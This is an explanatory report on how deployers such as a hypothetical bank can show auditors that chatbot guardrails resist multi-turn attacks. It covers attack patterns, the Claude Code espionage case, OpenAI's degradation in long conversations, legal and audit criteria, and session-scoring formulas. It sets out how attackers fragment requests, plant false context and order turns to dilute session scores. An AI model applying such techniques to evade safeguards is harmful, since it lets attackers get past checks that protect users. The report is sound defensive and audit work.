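# Evidence for auditors that AI guardrails withstand multi-turn attacks

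## Guardrails, sessions and audits: the background

A guardrail is a check around an AI model that blocks, changes, flags or escalates a user's input, the model's output, or an action the system takes for the user. Companies put guardrails around large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because training alone does not make the models refuse every harmful request. Many of these checks examine one exchange at a time, so an attacker can spread a forbidden request over a conversation in which no single message looks wrong. A company that tells an auditor its guardrails withstand such attacks needs evidence about whole conversations, which is harder to collect than evidence about single messages.

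A *turn* is one user message and the system's reply. A *session* is a series of turns that a company scores and logs as one unit. The company has to state where a session begins and ends, because the boundary could depend on a browser tab, a login or a calendar day, and an attacker who knows it can wait for a new session to begin. A *multi-turn attack* is an attempt to get a forbidden result over several turns, each of which may look harmless. A *turn score* rates the risk of one turn, while a *session score* is a running rating of all the turns so far. *Cumulative scoring* is any rule or model that calculates a session score from the session's history.

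### Where guardrails sit and who runs them

A hypothetical bank has a chat assistant that answers questions about fees, looks up a customer's recent payments, and can change a postal address or order a new card. The bank rents access to the underlying model from an AI company, the *provider*. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system into use for its customers or staff.

The bank can check a conversation at several points. An input guardrail checks the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output guardrail checks the reply before it reaches the customer. A tool guardrail checks the model's function calls, such as a request to change an address, before the bank's systems carry them out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, covers all of these and adds human approval, where the system pauses before a sensitive action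 until a person or a policy allows it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, also includes checks between input and output that monitor the model's internal activity while it works. A deployer that can reach a closed model only through the provider's interface normally cannot run those checks.

OpenAI warns that when a system passes work along a chain of AI agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the bank's assistant handed address changes to a second agent in the middle of a chain, neither type of guardrail would check the hand-off. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that performs the action.

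Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, distinguish the safeguards that developers build in during training from the classifiers, filters and monitors added when someone integrates a model into a product. They use the term "defence in depth" for stacking such layers so that if one fails, another may still hold. They add that sophisticated attacks tailored to each layer can get through several.

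The provider, then, answers mainly for how the model behaves before anyone builds on it. The deployer decides which tools the assistant has, what counts as a breach of policy, where the thresholds lie, where a session ends, what the logs keep and who reads the alarms. No provider can make those choices for a bank. Nor do a provider's own safeguards always travel with its model. OpenAI tells developers that applications on its programming interfaces do not automatically inherit the review step in Codex, its coding product, and that they have to add their own. (The law divides duties between the two roles in its own terms.)

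### How harmless turns add up

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) use the term *conversational risk accumulation* for conversations that become unsafe because of how acceptable turns combine. They propose five patterns as a starting point, but have not yet established that the categories are mutually exclusive or that different people would classify the same conversations the same way. The list is still the most useful guide for a deployer who wants to know what a message filter could miss, and the bank's assistant can illustrate each pattern.

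In *fragmentation*, the user splits a forbidden request into small questions with acceptable answers, then combines the answers. A dozen separate questions about transfers, limits and holds might add up to a guide to moving money past the bank's fraud checks, though each answer alone would be suitable for the bank's help pages. *Aggregation* works the same way on personal facts. The assistant refuses to give another customer's address, but over several turns it confirms the town, then the branch, then roughly when a new card arrived. Privacy researchers knew long before chatbots that details that reveal little separately can identify a person in combination.

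In *gradual conditioning*, the user weakens the assistant's refusals by rephrasing a refused request, pressing, and rewarding partial compliance. The bank's assistant might require a full identity check at first and later accept half of one. In *drift of purpose*, the subject of the conversation changes through steps that each seem reasonable. A customer might start by asking how to dispute a payment and end by asking for help inventing the evidence, possibly without having planned to.

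Unlike the other attacks, *poisoned context* can start doing damage with a single early turn. The user plants misleading text in the conversation, perhaps a passage written to look like bank policy, and the model treats it as trusted background from then on. The later requests can be ordinary.

These differences determine what a detector has to monitor. Conditioning is clearest in the assistant's replies, which change from refusing to helping, so a guardrail that checks only customers' messages may miss it. Detecting aggregation requires tracking everything the assistant has disclosed. Detecting drift requires a record of where the conversation began, and detecting poisoned context requires a check that still has access to turn 2 at turn 20.

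The five patterns share a formal condition. Let a session S consist of turns t₁ to tₙ. Let g(tᵢ) be the turn score of turn i, between 0 and 1, and let τ be the threshold at which the filter acts. Write y(S) = 1 if the session as a whole breaks policy. The failure occurs when

y(S) = 1, although max g(tᵢ) < τ.

Suppose the bank's filter blocks at τ = 0.7 and the messages in an eight-turn session score from 0.1 to 0.4. The filter passes all eight turns, and the customer gets something that policy forbids. The bank could catch this session by lowering τ to 0.35, but it would then also block every harmless customer who sends one message that scores 0.4. Whether a conversation meets the condition depends on the filter and its threshold, so a deployer's claim to be free of the problem means little unless the deployer specifies both.

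Mishra and colleagues also require that some scoring function that reads the history as well as the current turn reach a session threshold, θ. A function that flags every session would satisfy this requirement as written, so it is meaningful only alongside a limit on the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless sessions that the guardrail flags or blocks.

### Two documented cases

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers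 split the intrusion into small, innocent-seeming tasks and hid their purpose from Claude. They also claimed that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

According to the full report of the same title, the attackers' own software divided each operation into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking credentials. Each job, Anthropic wrote, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software also tracked the attack's progress and combined results from multiple sessions. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

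This is good evidence that capable attackers fragment their requests. It is weaker evidence that fragmentation got them past the guardrails, because Anthropic describes the role-play as the key and published no turn scores showing that every request fell below a filter's threshold. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. That supports looking at behaviour over time, though perhaps over longer periods than a session, because software outside Anthropic's systems linked the tasks across sessions. The case also offers a small lesson about records, since a day after publication Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

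The other case involves no attacker. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after cases of people turning to ChatGPT in acute crises. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a user who reveals suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT may respond properly at first by referring the user to a crisis line, but much later in the same long exchange, its reply could breach the safeguards.

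OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be, and it hedged the statement with "can sometimes" and "might". Still, a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. In one way, this case is more troubling for a deployer than the espionage. Fragmentation hides the purpose from the model without changing the model, but here the model's own behaviour changes as the conversation gets longer, so the same message could get a safe answer early on and an unsafe one much later. A tester who sends every message in a fresh session would never see this change.

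OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier warning signs. OpenAI also added *safety summaries*, short factual notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. In internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, with ChatGPT's default model at the time, the gains were 39% and 52% respectively.

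OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the gains are little help in judging how much danger remains. If the 50% is relative, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The company still calls the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge". Its work so far covers self-harm and harm to others, so a bank could not count on it to catch fraud.

### What an audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A qualified party carries it out to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

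People often confuse an audit with a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts that succeeded according to a stated *judge* (a person or a model) and within a stated *attempt budget* of turns, retries, restarts and strategies. Brundage and colleagues list red-teaming among the methods of an audit, and an auditor of the bank would want to see such results. But a red team only finds out whether particular people could break a particular version of the system in the time they had. The auditor also has to find out whether customers use that version, whether the guardrail ran all year, and whether anyone acted on the findings.

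A certificate is a statement that something met a set of requirements when somebody checked. AI systems change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues propose that certifications stay valid only while their assumptions hold, with an automatic downgrade or review after a material change. For the bank, a new model version from the provider would surely count as a material change.

Their proposals concern the developers of the most advanced models and explicitly leave out companies that only deploy other firms' systems, so a bank that uses their vocabulary does so by analogy. But their point that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited applies directly to the bank. The bank cannot arrange an audit of the model by itself, but it can ask the provider for evidence and record what it has had to take on trust.

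Audits also differ in how much confidence they give. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, defines two levels of assurance by their *engagement risk*, the risk that the practitioner draws an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, for example that the bank's session score worked as the bank described it from January to June. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance will overestimate what the bank has proved.

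The same standard requires criteria (the benchmarks for measuring the subject) and evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The IAASB also states that consulting work is not assurance. A security firm that tests the bank's assistant and advises on improvements may do good work without giving assurance in this sense.

Brundage and colleagues adapt the scale to AI with four levels. At the lowest, which they call limited assurance, auditors typically spend a few weeks with one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they can miss gaps between documents and practice. The next level, which Brundage and colleagues equate with reasonable assurance, takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

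*AS 2201* distinguishes between the design effectiveness and operating effectiveness of a control. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. The standard deals with controls over financial reporting, so it applies to guardrails again by analogy. *Design effectiveness* means that a control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. *Operating effectiveness* means that the control does run as designed and that the people operating it have the necessary competence and authority.

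The bank's session score could fail in design or in operation. If the score reset to zero whenever a customer opened a new chat window, the design would be at fault, even if the score operated as intended. A sound design could still fail in operation if the scoring service timed out for six weeks after a software update and let conversations through unscored. A red-team exercise in a test environment provides some evidence about the design but almost none about operation during those six weeks. One successful attack does not necessarily mean the control is ineffective. The PCAOB notes that a control can be effective despite some deviations, although it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works.

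### The bank in numbers

The hypothetical bank handles 100,000 sessions a month. A session starts with the customer's first message and ends after 30 minutes without another. Two guardrails apply to each session. A message filter scores each turn separately and blocks any turn whose score reaches a threshold. A session score rises or falls after every turn, and if it crosses its own threshold, the assistant loses access to its tools and a member of staff reads the conversation. Whatever gets past both guardrails is part of the bank's *residual risk*, the risk left after all controls. A named person must accept that risk in writing.

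If one session in 1,000 is hostile, the month contains 100 hostile sessions and 99,900 harmless ones. This rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and isn't based on any measurement. A real bank would struggle to measure its own rate, since an unnoticed attack looks like any other conversation in the records. Even if the session score caught every attack, a false positive rate of only 0.2% would produce about 200 false alarms, twice the number of attacks. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would still be about 200 false alarms but only 10 hostile sessions.

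## What laws and standards ask a deployer to show

If the bank's session score raises 200 false alarms a month, an auditor needs criteria to judge whether the control is good enough. These can come from a law, a published standard or the bank's own written policy. Laws and published standards differ in whom they bind and what evidence they name. Most require some testing against attacks but don't specify whether an attack is one message or a whole conversation, so the bank has to decide.

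### The EU AI Act

Of the main criteria, only the EU AI Act is binding law. Its most demanding rules apply to *high-risk* systems, including those used for a purpose listed in its Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, and pricing in life and health insurance as examples. A bank's assistant that answers questions about fees and changes addresses probably falls outside the list, but it would be included if the bank let it assess loan applicants' creditworthiness.

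In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the purposes in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards were late, but the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A loan assistant that the bank launched in mid-2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for some time, though switching to a new underlying model might well bring it under them.

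In December 2026, an auditor can assess whether a bank is ready for the high-risk rules but cannot find it in breach of them, because they do not yet apply. The duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not concern multi-turn attacks.

Three articles of the EU AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, matter most here, and the provider of a high-risk system has to meet all three. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, consider foreseeable misuse, test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 12 requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures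 where appropriate against poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

None of the three mentions multi-turn attacks. The closest is Article 12's requirement that certain biometric identification systems log the start and end of each use, which does not apply to chatbots. Still, a provider would struggle to argue that Article 9 excludes multi-turn attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of safeguards failing over a series of requests or a long conversation, so this kind of failure is surely foreseeable by now.

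Article 15 is less clear. Its cybersecurity paragraph concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A customer who logs in properly and then talks the assistant out of an identity check is authorised to use the system but not to skip the check. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. The Act also leaves the measurement of robustness to future benchmarks, which the European Commission is supposed to encourage.

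Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises them: follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, manage the input data, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. An auditor could ask the bank for records of each. Article 26 does not require deployers to run their own adversarial tests.

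The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has two qualifications that affect a bank. First, the deployer must keep only the logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, as far as the deployer controls them. If the bank bought its session score as a separate product, a lawyer could argue that the score's records are not logs of the AI system. The bank would be unwise to rely on that argument, because without those records it could not show that the score ever ran. Second, a financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so an auditor would have to look to banking rules for the monitoring criteria.

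A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists the triggers: putting one's own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or repurposing a system for a high-risk use. The bank would meet the last of these if it used a general-purpose assistant to assess loan applicants. It would then have to ensure that the system met Articles 9, 12 and 15, and evidence from the model's supplier would cover only part of that.

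The bank might count as a provider even without Article 25. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that combines a rented model with its own tools, instructions and guardrails may fit that definition from the first day. The bank would then be the provider of the assistant, while the AI company would be the provider of the model.

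The supplier may already hold some relevant evidence. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A bank could ask its supplier whether those tests included multi-turn conversations, although the results would cover the model without the bank's tools and guardrails.

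### Guidance and management standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which organises AI risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the framework as risk-management guidance with no direct path to certification. A bank can still adopt it as internal policy, and an auditor can then check whether the bank followed that policy.

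*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of attacks on AI models, reports that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile both include adversarial testing under the Measure function. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a draft in December 2025, connects AI risk management with the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. According to the study, none of these documents specifies whether the adversary in a test gets one message or many.

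Organisations can be certified against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but Zeltser points out that it targets the management system and not the behaviour of an AI agent. The management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. Auditors gather evidence through interviews, system testing and document reviews, according to the audit firm Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*. The bank could hold a valid certificate even if its session score missed half of all multi-turn attacks, as long as it had a working process for finding and handling such problems. Readers should also check the certificate's scope. One of Sensiba's sample scope statements covers a company's role in delivering a single named AI agent, so a bank's certificate might cover its fraud models but not its chat assistant.

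The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) fit the bank's position much better. The Alliance, an industry body, wrote them for auditors of organisations that use other companies' AI services and are responsible for their own controls. They are not binding by themselves. For input checks (AIS-09), the auditor should look for a policy on adversarial inputs, checks tailored to the application, regular red-team exercises, improvements based on the findings, and defined metrics of effectiveness. The guideline on output checks (AIS-10) has almost the same list and adds the danger of an assistant with too much power to act.

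Several other guidelines would help the bank's auditor build a good file on the assistant. Independent assessments should take place at least once a year, and the customer should not rely solely on the provider's audits. The auditor should review risks that the provider has not fully mitigated, ask how the customer maintains assurance when the provider updates a model, and check that the customer has a formal process for accepting the risk when it puts off a fix.

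A deployer's evidence for AIS-09 might contain nothing about conversations. The control names linguistic, coding, token-based and multimodal attacks, all defined by the form of the input. A bank customer who collects another person's address over six polite questions uses none of these in any obvious way, unless "linguistic" covers everything people write. The guidelines mention session monitoring under A&A-01, but as an example of how a company can audit its employees' use of AI tools. An auditor could apply the idea to the bank's customers, though the guideline does not require it.

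### AIUC-1, requirement by requirement

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, publishes a private standard, AIUC-1. It applies only to companies that seek certification. Accredited auditors assess a company's controls each year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, held a consultation titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AIUC's July 2026 supplement to its response lists the requirements and controls in the latest release of AIUC-1. AIUC sorts the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". Seven of the 51 active requirements bear most directly on multi-turn attacks.

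AIUC's B001 covers adversarial testing by a third party. The company should draw up a taxonomy of attacks, test at least quarterly, record the test cases, methods and outcomes, and assign owners and deadlines for fixes. Examples include red-teaming, jailbreak attempts and simulated malicious tool calls. A tester could carry out any of these with one prompt or over twenty turns, and a report on one-prompt tests would satisfy the wording as well as a report on multi-turn tests.

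The same problem affects C010, which requires outside experts to test for harmful outputs at least every three months. The company should keep records of the assessors' qualifications and independence, the scope of the tests, the results and the fixes. The only benchmark AIUC names here is ToxiGen, a collection of separate statements about minority groups. It can test how well a model handles hateful language, but not whether the bank's assistant produces harmful outputs when a user keeps pressing it over several turns.

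C002 concerns internal testing before deployment. The company should document the results, assess the risks of any problems it found, including residual risk, and get sign-off from an accountable person. C002 applies to changes that need formal review, as defined in requirement E004. These include a new model, a material change to the system's standing instructions, the addition or removal of a guardrail, and other material changes, such as one that moves evaluation results by 10%.

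The bank might raise its session-score threshold because staff are tired of false alarms. This neither adds nor removes a guardrail. If the bank's evaluations consist of single prompts, their results will not change either, because no single prompt reaches the session threshold. The bank could therefore weaken its main defence against multi-turn attacks without triggering the review. AIUC-1 allows it to close this gap by naming threshold changes in its own list.

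Three requirements deal with live controls. Under B005, the company should filter inputs before they reach the model, with confidence thresholds based on the category and severity of the risk. The bank's message filter would meet B005, so a company can comply using the type of guardrail that multi-turn attacks get around. The company "may" also check the filter's accuracy and its false positives and negatives, but it doesn't have to.

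Under B002, which is broader, the company should monitor for adversarial inputs, raise alerts, log and escalate suspected attacks, and review its detection rules every quarter. A session score would be a good way to meet B002, but so would a list of suspicious phrases. The review should include an analysis of patterns in past incidents, which could reveal attacks spread over several turns but would help only with attacks that somebody had already noticed.

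C004 comes closest to the idea of a session. It requires safeguards against outputs outside the system's purpose, and AIUC's examples of controls include "escalating or restricting access for repeated violations". To count repeated violations, a company needs some record of what a user has done, but it would count only individual turns that crossed a boundary. The count could catch a customer who keeps making requests the filter recognises as forbidden, but it would still be zero at the end of the bank's eight-turn session, where every message passed the filter.

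E015 requires logs that support investigations, audits and explanations of the system's behaviour. The company should log inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, with suitable retention periods and access controls. It may also record complete chains of agent actions and add protections that reveal missing or reordered events. Both optional measures matter a great deal when the evidence depends on the order of the turns. AIUC requires neither a session identifier nor a record of the session score, so a company could keep every message and still be unable to reconstruct why its guardrail acted.

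None of the seven requirements or the controls beneath them mentions multi-turn testing or session scoring. AIUC keeps a separate public list of evidence items, which specifies which items are mandatory and takes precedence over the July document. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board describes some of these items, such as adversarial testing for B001, pre-deployment test records for C002 and activity logs for E015. Those descriptions don't mention multi-turn testing either, but they are short and cover only some of the items. An auditor would need to check the current wording of each item on the full list before concluding that AIUC-1 never requires multi-turn testing.

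AIUC's advice to the Board goes further in this respect than the July requirements. AIUC proposes that monitoring should evaluate "the sequence and consequences of actions as well as final outputs". It also argues that a provider's certificate cannot show whether a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use of AI, so the bank needs a review of the system it runs. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but this argument is sound because the bank sets its own thresholds and session boundaries.

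### Five steps for evaluating a safeguard

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a method that a bank can borrow. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* are recommendations to the developers of the most advanced models about preventing misuse. They bind no one, and deployers are not their audience. The institute also provides a template of questions, which a bank could adapt. The process has five steps:

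1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what assumptions apply. The bank might write that no customer may obtain another customer's address through the assistant, assuming that the attacker has a genuine account and a few hours to spare.
2. List the safeguards. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful results, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. The bank's session score belongs to the first type, its login checks to the second, and a monthly review of missed attacks to the third.
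3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-team exercises against the whole system or single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. Third parties can gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks can defeat safeguards that worked at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in step 1, and write the justification down. The institute sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise it.

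The institute's summary of the process does not mention multi-turn attacks, but the first step can cover them, depending on how the bank words its requirement. That wording matters more than anything in the template. If the bank requires that no customer may obtain another person's address, the requirement applies however many messages the customer sends. If the bank then tested only single messages, an auditor could object at step 5 that the evidence did not support the claim. The auditor could not make that objection if the bank had required only that the filter block harmful messages.

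### What the frameworks leave open

The newest American initiative covers six model developers and places no duty on deployers. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments from September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) discusses in *What's In A Name?*. The initiative may help the bank indirectly if its supplier is one of the six and agrees to share the auditors' findings.

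Conley and Chang write that the three NIST documents and Article 15 of the AI Act do not specify the *interaction regime*, meaning whether the tester sends single prompts or adapts over several turns. They add that these documents do not require results for each attack strategy, or labels showing how much data supports each result. Cisco sells AI security products and would benefit from stricter testing rules, so these claims deserve checking.

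The claim holds for Article 15, which lists types of attack but doesn't specify whether they take one turn or several. It also holds for two sets of criteria that Conley and Chang did not discuss, the July requirements and controls of AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines on security testing and on input and output checks. The other two omissions are weaker evidence, because they concern a reporting format that Cisco itself proposes. Deployers are not exempt from testing conversations just because a text doesn't mention multi-turn attacks. Foreseeable misuse under Article 9 and adversarial testing under B001 are both broad enough to include these attacks, and an auditor who knows the subject could insist on testing them.

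A less demanding auditor could accept much weaker evidence under the same wording. In Cisco's tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% of the time over multiple turns. A company could present either figure as the result of adversarial testing. Someone comparing two companies' reports might conclude that one was nine times safer when the companies had only tested differently.

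The bank can prevent this by adding the missing part to its own criteria. ISAE 3000 allows an organisation to develop its own criteria, provided they are suitable and available to the report's readers. The bank's policy could require that every adversarial test include multi-turn attacks, that their results be reported separately from single-message results, and that any change to the session threshold or session boundary trigger a new test. An auditor could then check whether the bank had followed the policy.

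| Criterion | Evidence named | Gap on multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 12 and 15 (providers of high-risk systems) | Risk management records, tests against preset thresholds, automatic logs, security measures | No mention of turns; Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse; not yet in application |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (deployers of high-risk systems) | Human oversight, monitoring, logs for at least six months, incident reports | No duty to run adversarial tests; not yet in application |
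| NIST framework, generative AI profile and draft Cyber AI Profile (voluntary) | Adversarial testing under the Measure function of the framework and the generative AI profile | Interaction regime unspecified, according to Conley and Chang |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (organisations seeking a certificate) | Interviews, system testing, document reviews | Certifies the management system, not the assistant's behaviour |
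| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines (auditors of AI customers) | Red-team findings, resulting improvements, metrics for input and output checks | Attack types describe single inputs; session monitoring concerns employees |
| AIUC-1 B001 | Quarterly adversarial tests, methods, outcomes, fixes | One-prompt tests satisfy the wording |
| AIUC-1 B002 | Alerts, attack logs, quarterly reviews of detection | No session score required |
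| AIUC-1 B005 | Input filter with confidence thresholds | A filter that scores each message alone is enough |
| AIUC-1 C002 | Test results before deployment, risk assessment, sign-off | A new session threshold may escape review |
| AIUC-1 C004 | Blocked requests, records of boundary violations | Counts only turns that are violations in themselves |
| AIUC-1 C010 | Quarterly outside tests for harmful outputs | The one named benchmark consists of separate statements |
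| AIUC-1 E015 | Logs of inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | No session identifier or session score required |
| AI Security Institute's five steps (recommendations to frontier developers) | Stated requirements, list of safeguards, test evidence, reassessment plan, written justification | Covers conversations only if the stated requirement does |
| White House timetable (six developers) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; minimum control standards due in January 2027 | No duty on deployers |

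## How cumulative scoring works

The bank's policy can require a new test whenever the session threshold changes, but a threshold of 0.7 has no clear meaning until the bank has documented how it calculates the session score. Published methods differ mainly in the inputs they use. The simplest use only the turn scores. Others also measure features of the conversation, such as how much the assistant has disclosed, or reprocess the whole transcript after every turn.

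### The ceiling on averages

An obvious way to combine turn scores is to average them, perhaps giving later turns more weight. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, examines a version in which the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. With sᵢ for the score of turn i and wᵢ for its weight, the formula is

session score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ).

This score can never exceed the highest turn score, M. Every sᵢ is at most M and every weight is positive, so the numerator is at most M × (w₁ + … + wₙ). Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a score of at most M. This limit holds for any choice of positive weights.

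If the bank blocks sessions that average 0.7, the same threshold as its message filter, the eight-turn session whose messages scored from 0.1 to 0.4 passes because its average is at most 0.4. Any session that averages at least 0.7 must contain a turn that scores at least 0.7, which the message filter would already have blocked. Lowering the session threshold to 0.35 would also stop harmless customers, just as lowering the message filter's threshold would.

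An average also doesn't rise when an attacker keeps sending turns with the same score. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 have the same average as one. The exponentially weighted moving average, which engineers use to monitor production lines, updates a running value by zₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, where sₜ is the score for turn t and λ is between 0 and 1. It is still an average, so if it starts at zero, it can't exceed the highest single-turn score.

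### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds to it. Corll wrote the formula for a *proxy*, a program between an application and the model that has to decide quickly and without asking another language model. The proxy searches user messages and tool results for suspicious phrasing in several categories, each with a fixed weight. Attempts to give the model a new role weigh 0.5, planting instructions for later weighs 0.4, and false claims of permission and probing of the limits weigh 0.3 each. A turn score is the sum of the weights that match, up to 1. With the default parameters,

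session score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (matching turns ÷ all turns) + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1) + bonuses.

Corll caps the result at 1 and keeps the category term from falling below 0. One bonus adds 0.2 when turn scores rise over at least three turns. Another adds 0.7 when a user keeps resending nearly the same message. The proxy blocks the request if the session score is 0.7 or more.

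In one of Corll's worked examples, a session has turn scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.3. One turn in four matches, so the session scores 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.4125, and the proxy allows it. In another, the turn scores are 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5. Two turns match in two different categories, so the session scores 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875. The proxy blocks it, although no single turn reached 0.7.

The same match produces a higher score in a shorter session. Scoring begins with the second user message by default. In a two-message session, a single match worth 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, which would end a harmless customer's conversation over one unlucky phrase. The same phrase in a four-message session would score 0.6125 and pass.

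Long sessions have the opposite problem, *dilution*. If four turns each score 0.5 in one category and make up the whole session, the session scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If the same four turns are part of a 40-turn session, it scores 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.545, well below the threshold. With a peak of 0.5 and a single category, the proxy blocks only if at least four-ninths of the turns match.

The order of the turns matters too, because the proxy recalculates the score with every request. If the four suspicious turns came first, the proxy would block the second one. An attacker therefore has to put the harmless questions first or mix them in, which is easy in a bank's chat. Corll found harmless opening turns in some of the attacks that the formula missed. A deployer could count matching turns instead of calculating their share, but then a harmless customer's score would gradually rise over a long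 chat.

The formula also depends entirely on the turn scorer. If a customer collects someone's address through polite questions that match no pattern, every turn scores 0, and so does the session. The proxy doesn't score the assistant's replies, so it can miss gradual conditioning.

### The cumulative sum

Factories have used another method since the 1950s, when the statistician E. S. Page devised the *cumulative sum* to detect small, lasting changes in a production process. Applied to turn scores, it is

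Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), with S₀ = 0.

After each turn, the system adds the turn's score to a running sum and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. Harmless turns mostly score below k, so they usually lower the sum, which can't fall below zero. Turns that score above k raise the sum, and the system triggers an alarm when it reaches a set level. In SAS's *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for a statistics program, k is the *reference value* and the alarm level is the *decision interval*.

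Suppose the bank sets k = 0.2 and the alarm at 1, and that harmless turns score 0. The spacing of the suspicious turns then decides everything:

| Pattern of turn scores | Running sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every turn | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | Turn 4 |
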